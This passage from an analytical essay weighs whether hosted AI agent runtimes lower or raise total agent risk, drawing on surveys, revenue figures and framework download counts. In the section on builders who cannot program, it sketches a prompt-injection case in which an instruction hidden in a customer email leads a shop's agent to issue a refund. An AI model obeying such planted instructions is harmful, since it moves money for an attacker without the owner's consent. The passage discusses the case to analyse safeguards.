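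In the model, all agents are equally powerful, but one that pays refunds can do more harm than ten that summarize delivery notes. Hosting can also change what an agent can do. Anthropic quotes a customer whose hosted agent writes whatever tool it needs. Otherwise, the customer says, it would have had to build a tool for every kind of question its users might ask. In the model, that agent would count only as a replacement for a much more limited one.

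Faults in a hosted runtime can also affect many agents at once, so the same average risk may arrive as rare, large failures.

The biggest gap is that nobody knows r, and it is probably not a single number. A vault makes stolen keys much less of a risk but does very little about an agent with too much access. For some agents r could even be above 1, for example if a builder who used to watch the agent in a terminal now lets it run unattended every night. In that case hosting would raise total risk even if every hosted agent replaced another one.

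Comparing failure rates on and off the developers' servers wouldn't show whether hosting makes agents safer. A competent attacker avoids full hosting, so most deliberately harmful agents run elsewhere. Hosted agents would therefore look safer even if hosting had no effect.

### How fast the number of agents is growing

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among respondents from firms with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their firm was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller firms, the figure stayed at about 22%.

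These figures count firms, so a firm with three agents counts as much as one with 3,000. Most of the change came from large firms that had already been experimenting with agents or piloting them. The share of large firms with no agents at all fell only from 30% to 27%. Hosted runtimes are meant to make it easier to move from a pilot to regular use. But Anthropic's service had been open for less than a month when the survey began, and OpenAI's did not yet exist, so hosting can explain very little of this rise.

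Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing gives a better idea of volume. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from more than 950 the year before. Customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, counting those who had cut back or left.

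Spending is a poor substitute for a count of agents. It also covers chat and coding help, and a customer can spend more by running longer tasks or choosing a more expensive model. Falling costs can have the opposite effect, hiding growth in use. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, a task costs 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, so a customer can run two-thirds more tasks for the same money.

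Still, this spending rose ninefold, so even if the number of agents grew by only a third of that factor, it tripled. That is above every limit in the table except the one for full hosting with r = 0.1. Total risk from agents has therefore probably risen, but no developer's hosted service was widely available for most of that year.

Demand within a single organization can also grow greatly. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the list-price value of Anthropic's own Claude use rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Its staff grew only about fivefold over a much longer period, from the end of 2024, so nearly all of the rise came from more use per person. Anthropic is hardly typical, since it is an AI company and doesn't pay list prices, but its experience suggests that the number of agents a firm needs isn't fixed.

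*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) cites a projection of more than 100 times as many agents in 2036 as in 2026. The projection is speculative, but in the model, growth of that size would raise total risk despite almost any safeguard. Even if developers hosted every agent by 2036, each would have to carry less than 1% of the risk of an agent run elsewhere to keep the total from rising.

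### Whether hosting makes building faster

Anthropic advertised Claude Managed Agents as a way to reach production "10x faster". The Decoder's *Anthropic launches managed infrastructure for autonomous AI agents* rightly presents this as the company's claim. Anthropic supports it only with customer statements. One customer reports cutting development time tenfold, another reports building a meeting preparation agent three times faster, and several say a job took weeks instead of months.

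None of the quoted customers describes how it measured the time saved, and Anthropic was unlikely to publish a quote from a customer who found the service slow. It is still plausible that hosting saves a good deal of time, because builders no longer have to write their own sandboxing, crash recovery and session storage.

These statements are more useful as clues to what the customers would have done otherwise. The table sorts six of them, and its last column is an inference because the companies did not ask this question.

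| Customer | What it reports | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ciridae (OpenAI) | Subagents were awkward to manage in its "old setup" | Replacement |
| Sentry (Anthropic) | One engineer built an agent that fixes the bugs an existing agent finds, in weeks instead of months | An agent that arrived sooner |
| Atlassian (Anthropic) | It builds agents into its Jira software in weeks instead of months | Agents that arrived sooner |
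| Rakuten (Anthropic) | Specialist agents for several departments, each ready within about a week | Mostly addition |
| Long Lake (OpenAI) | New agents in hours, for businesses from home services to architecture | Mostly addition |
| Vibecode (Anthropic) | Its users set up agents at least ten times quicker, and it expects a "surge" of new apps | Addition |

The software companies near the top of the table already knew how to build agents and had products to put them in, so they would very likely have built their agents without hosting. Rakuten might have built one or two agents for its most valuable work, but it probably wouldn't have built one for each department if every agent had taken months.

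Coding agents, like hosting, have made agents easier to build. *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's Codex in the role of a programmer new to each of 51 Python frameworks. Codex could read each framework's documentation and source code, and had five minutes per framework to write and repair an agent for each of four standard tests. It succeeded in 57% of attempts, at a cost of $0.60 to $3.40 per agent.

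Success here means only that the agent could run the test. With the median framework, the agents completed 32% of the tasks, so they were not finished products. But the experiment shows that anyone with a coding agent can now get a basic agent loop for a few dollars without using a hosted runtime. This weakens the claim that hosting is the reason there are so many agents. Hosting mainly removes the later work of keeping an agent running, which is a real obstacle for a business but a much smaller one for a hobbyist with a laptop.

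### The missing figure for the hosted share

The share of agents that are hosted can't be calculated, because the model developers don't seem to have published how many agents they host, though they know the number, and nobody knows how many agents there are in total. OpenAI said in April 2026 that more than 4 million people used Codex every week, but that is a count of people, not agents, and many of those people run Codex on their own computers.

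Even a count of agents made with Claude Managed Agents would no longer show what share of agents Anthropic hosts, because since November it has let some customers run the service in their own cloud or on their own premises. Amazon's version of OpenAI's harness raises a similar problem, because Amazon runs the agent loop rather than OpenAI.

Downloads of SDKs are easier to find. Huang and colleagues ranked their 51 frameworks by monthly downloads from the main public store of Python packages. LangChain came first, followed by Anthropic's SDK, LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, with Google's kit in eighth place. So builders still rely heavily on frameworks that don't come from a model developer, but the ranking can't say much more than that, for several reasons:

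- A server that reinstalls its software for every test can download the same library hundreds of times, while an agent that runs for a year may need one download.
- Some frameworks bring others with them. LangGraph depends on LangChain, so one installation can count for both.
- The Anthropic entry appears only as "Anthropic SDK". This could mean the general library for calling Claude, which many programs use without being agents.
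- Hosted agents may not show up at all. OpenAI's sample code for its hosted service uses the company's ordinary API library, so an outsider can't distinguish that download from one for a chatbot.

Popularity on GitHub is even less reliable. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) found that MetaGPT had 48,700 stars but appeared in only two of the sampled projects, while LangGraph had 9,600 stars and appeared in 26. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which studied 15 frameworks up to March 2026, counted code contributors instead of stars. LangChain had 5,362, Google's kit 621 and OpenAI's 438. However, LangChain started more than two years earlier, and most people who use a library never contribute to it.

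*Agentic Much?* (2026) found files associated with coding agents in about 12% of the GitHub projects it examined, and in about 26% of Microsoft's. This is decent independent evidence that programmers have adopted coding agents. But the count misses agents that leave no files and agents that work on something other than code, and a file doesn't show whose servers the agent ran on.

Judging by revenue, a large part of Claude's use was probably outside Claude Managed Agents, which ran only on Anthropic's own infrastructure when it launched in April. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026) reports that more than half of the customers spending at least $100,000 a year use both Anthropic's platform for builders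 and applications such as Claude Code, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. This shows that agents with Anthropic's own harness are spreading among large customers, but not whether they have replaced other agents.

None of these figures shows whether a developer hosts 5% or 50% of the agents that use its models, so the starting share of 10% and the later share of 60% in the worked example are guesses.

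### Builders who can't program

Getting started with a hosted runtime no longer requires much programming. In June 2026, Anthropic said people could describe an agent in plain language in its console and have it ready to deploy "in minutes". Vibecode says the service opens up new possibilities for "developers and vibe coders alike". Vibe coders tell an AI what program they want and use the result without necessarily understanding the code.

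So far, however, people who don't program seem to account for little of the heaviest use. Rijo reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't use it for coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. According to IT之家, the top 5% of enterprise customers using Claude Code spend about 20 times as much per month as an ordinary customer that doesn't use it. McKinsey's results for smaller firms also fit this pattern. These firms have fewer engineers and so stand to gain the most from ready-made infrastructure, yet the share scaling agents stayed flat. The survey may have been too early to show an effect, since all of the hosted services were new or not yet released.

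Whether ready-made defaults make these builders' agents safer depends on what they would use otherwise. Suppose the shop's owner, who can't program, wants an agent to answer complaints. If she asks a coding agent to write one from scratch, it may well put her payment key in a file that the new agent can read, and set up no useful log. A hosted runtime stores the key in a vault and keeps a log from the start, which is a big improvement for someone who wouldn't know to ask for either.

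But the owner still decides what the agent can do. She might connect her email and the shop's payment account because both seem relevant to complaints, and leave the sandbox's internet access open because that is the default. If a dishonest customer then hides an instruction in an email, the agent could issue a refund without anyone stealing the key. A programmer would more likely have given the agent a tool that can only issue refunds up to a small amount, but the owner may not know that such a limit is possible.

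Better defaults could fix some of this. For example, a runtime could start with the network closed and require approval for payments until the builder turns that off. These changes would lower r, but they wouldn't make the owner's agent a replacement for another agent. If she would otherwise have answered the complaints herself, even a well-protected agent adds some risk. And if she would otherwise have used a finished product such as ChatGPT Work, the developer was going to run her agent anyway, so hosting changes little.

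### Which claim has the better case

People who expect hosting to reduce risk can point out that agents were already multiplying before it existed. By the spring of 2026, large firms were moving from pilots to regular use, and a coding agent could write a basic agent loop for a few dollars. If a firm is going to run an agent anyway, it is better for someone who understands credentials and sandboxes to run the difficult parts. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals Claude Managed Agents, promises to make agent building '10x faster'* likewise says that centralized platforms give developers and customers more control over safety, at the risk of tying customers to one supplier.

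However, the builders most likely to switch to hosting are often the ones who need it least. A software company with experienced engineers would have built its agent anyway and probably protected it fairly well. Hosting helps careless or inexperienced builders far more, but many of them wouldn't have built an agent without it.

The effect of hosting on total risk depends on how many hosted agents replace other agents, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an experienced firm's own agent has a risk of 1, its hosted agent has a risk of 0.8, and nine in ten such hosted agents are replacements. Each hosted agent adds 0.8 and removes 0.9 on average, so total risk falls by 0.1. Now suppose a beginner's home-made agent has a risk of 3 and the hosted version has a risk of 1, but only one in ten hosted versions is a replacement. Each hosted version adds 1 and removes 0.3 on average, so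 total risk rises by 0.7. One beginner's hosted agent would therefore cancel the reduction from seven experienced firms' hosted agents, even though it is a third as risky as the home-made version.

The argument that hosting mainly adds agents depends on this kind of builder, and on how much more people use something once it becomes easy. Neither Rakuten nor Long Lake appears to have moved existing agents to a hosted runtime. Model developers also have an incentive to encourage customers to run more agents, because they earn their money from tokens.

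But hosting may not have caused the recent surge in use. Anthropic's revenue rose about 147% between the first and second quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and then 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Growth therefore slowed while hosted runtimes were becoming more widely available. The article says demand for Claude Code and other products may be nearing saturation. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents also said that operating costs such as tokens had limited their use of AI, and hosting does little to reduce those costs.

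On this evidence, hosting has probably caused only a small part of the growth in agents so far. Among experienced software companies, it seems mostly to replace home-made agents or get new ones running a few months earlier, which should lower risk slightly. The larger danger would come later, if many people who would never otherwise have built an agent start building them and connecting them to email and payments. The developers' marketing suggests that they want more people to do this.

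The developers could easily collect much of the missing data. They could ask new customers what they used before and whether they would have built the agent anyway, then publish the totals. They could also use their own records to count how many hosted agents have open internet access, can spend money, or never ask a person for approval. These figures wouldn't be enough to calculate r, because nobody has the same records for agents elsewhere, but they would show whether the new customers are mostly firms like Sentry or mostly owners of small shops.
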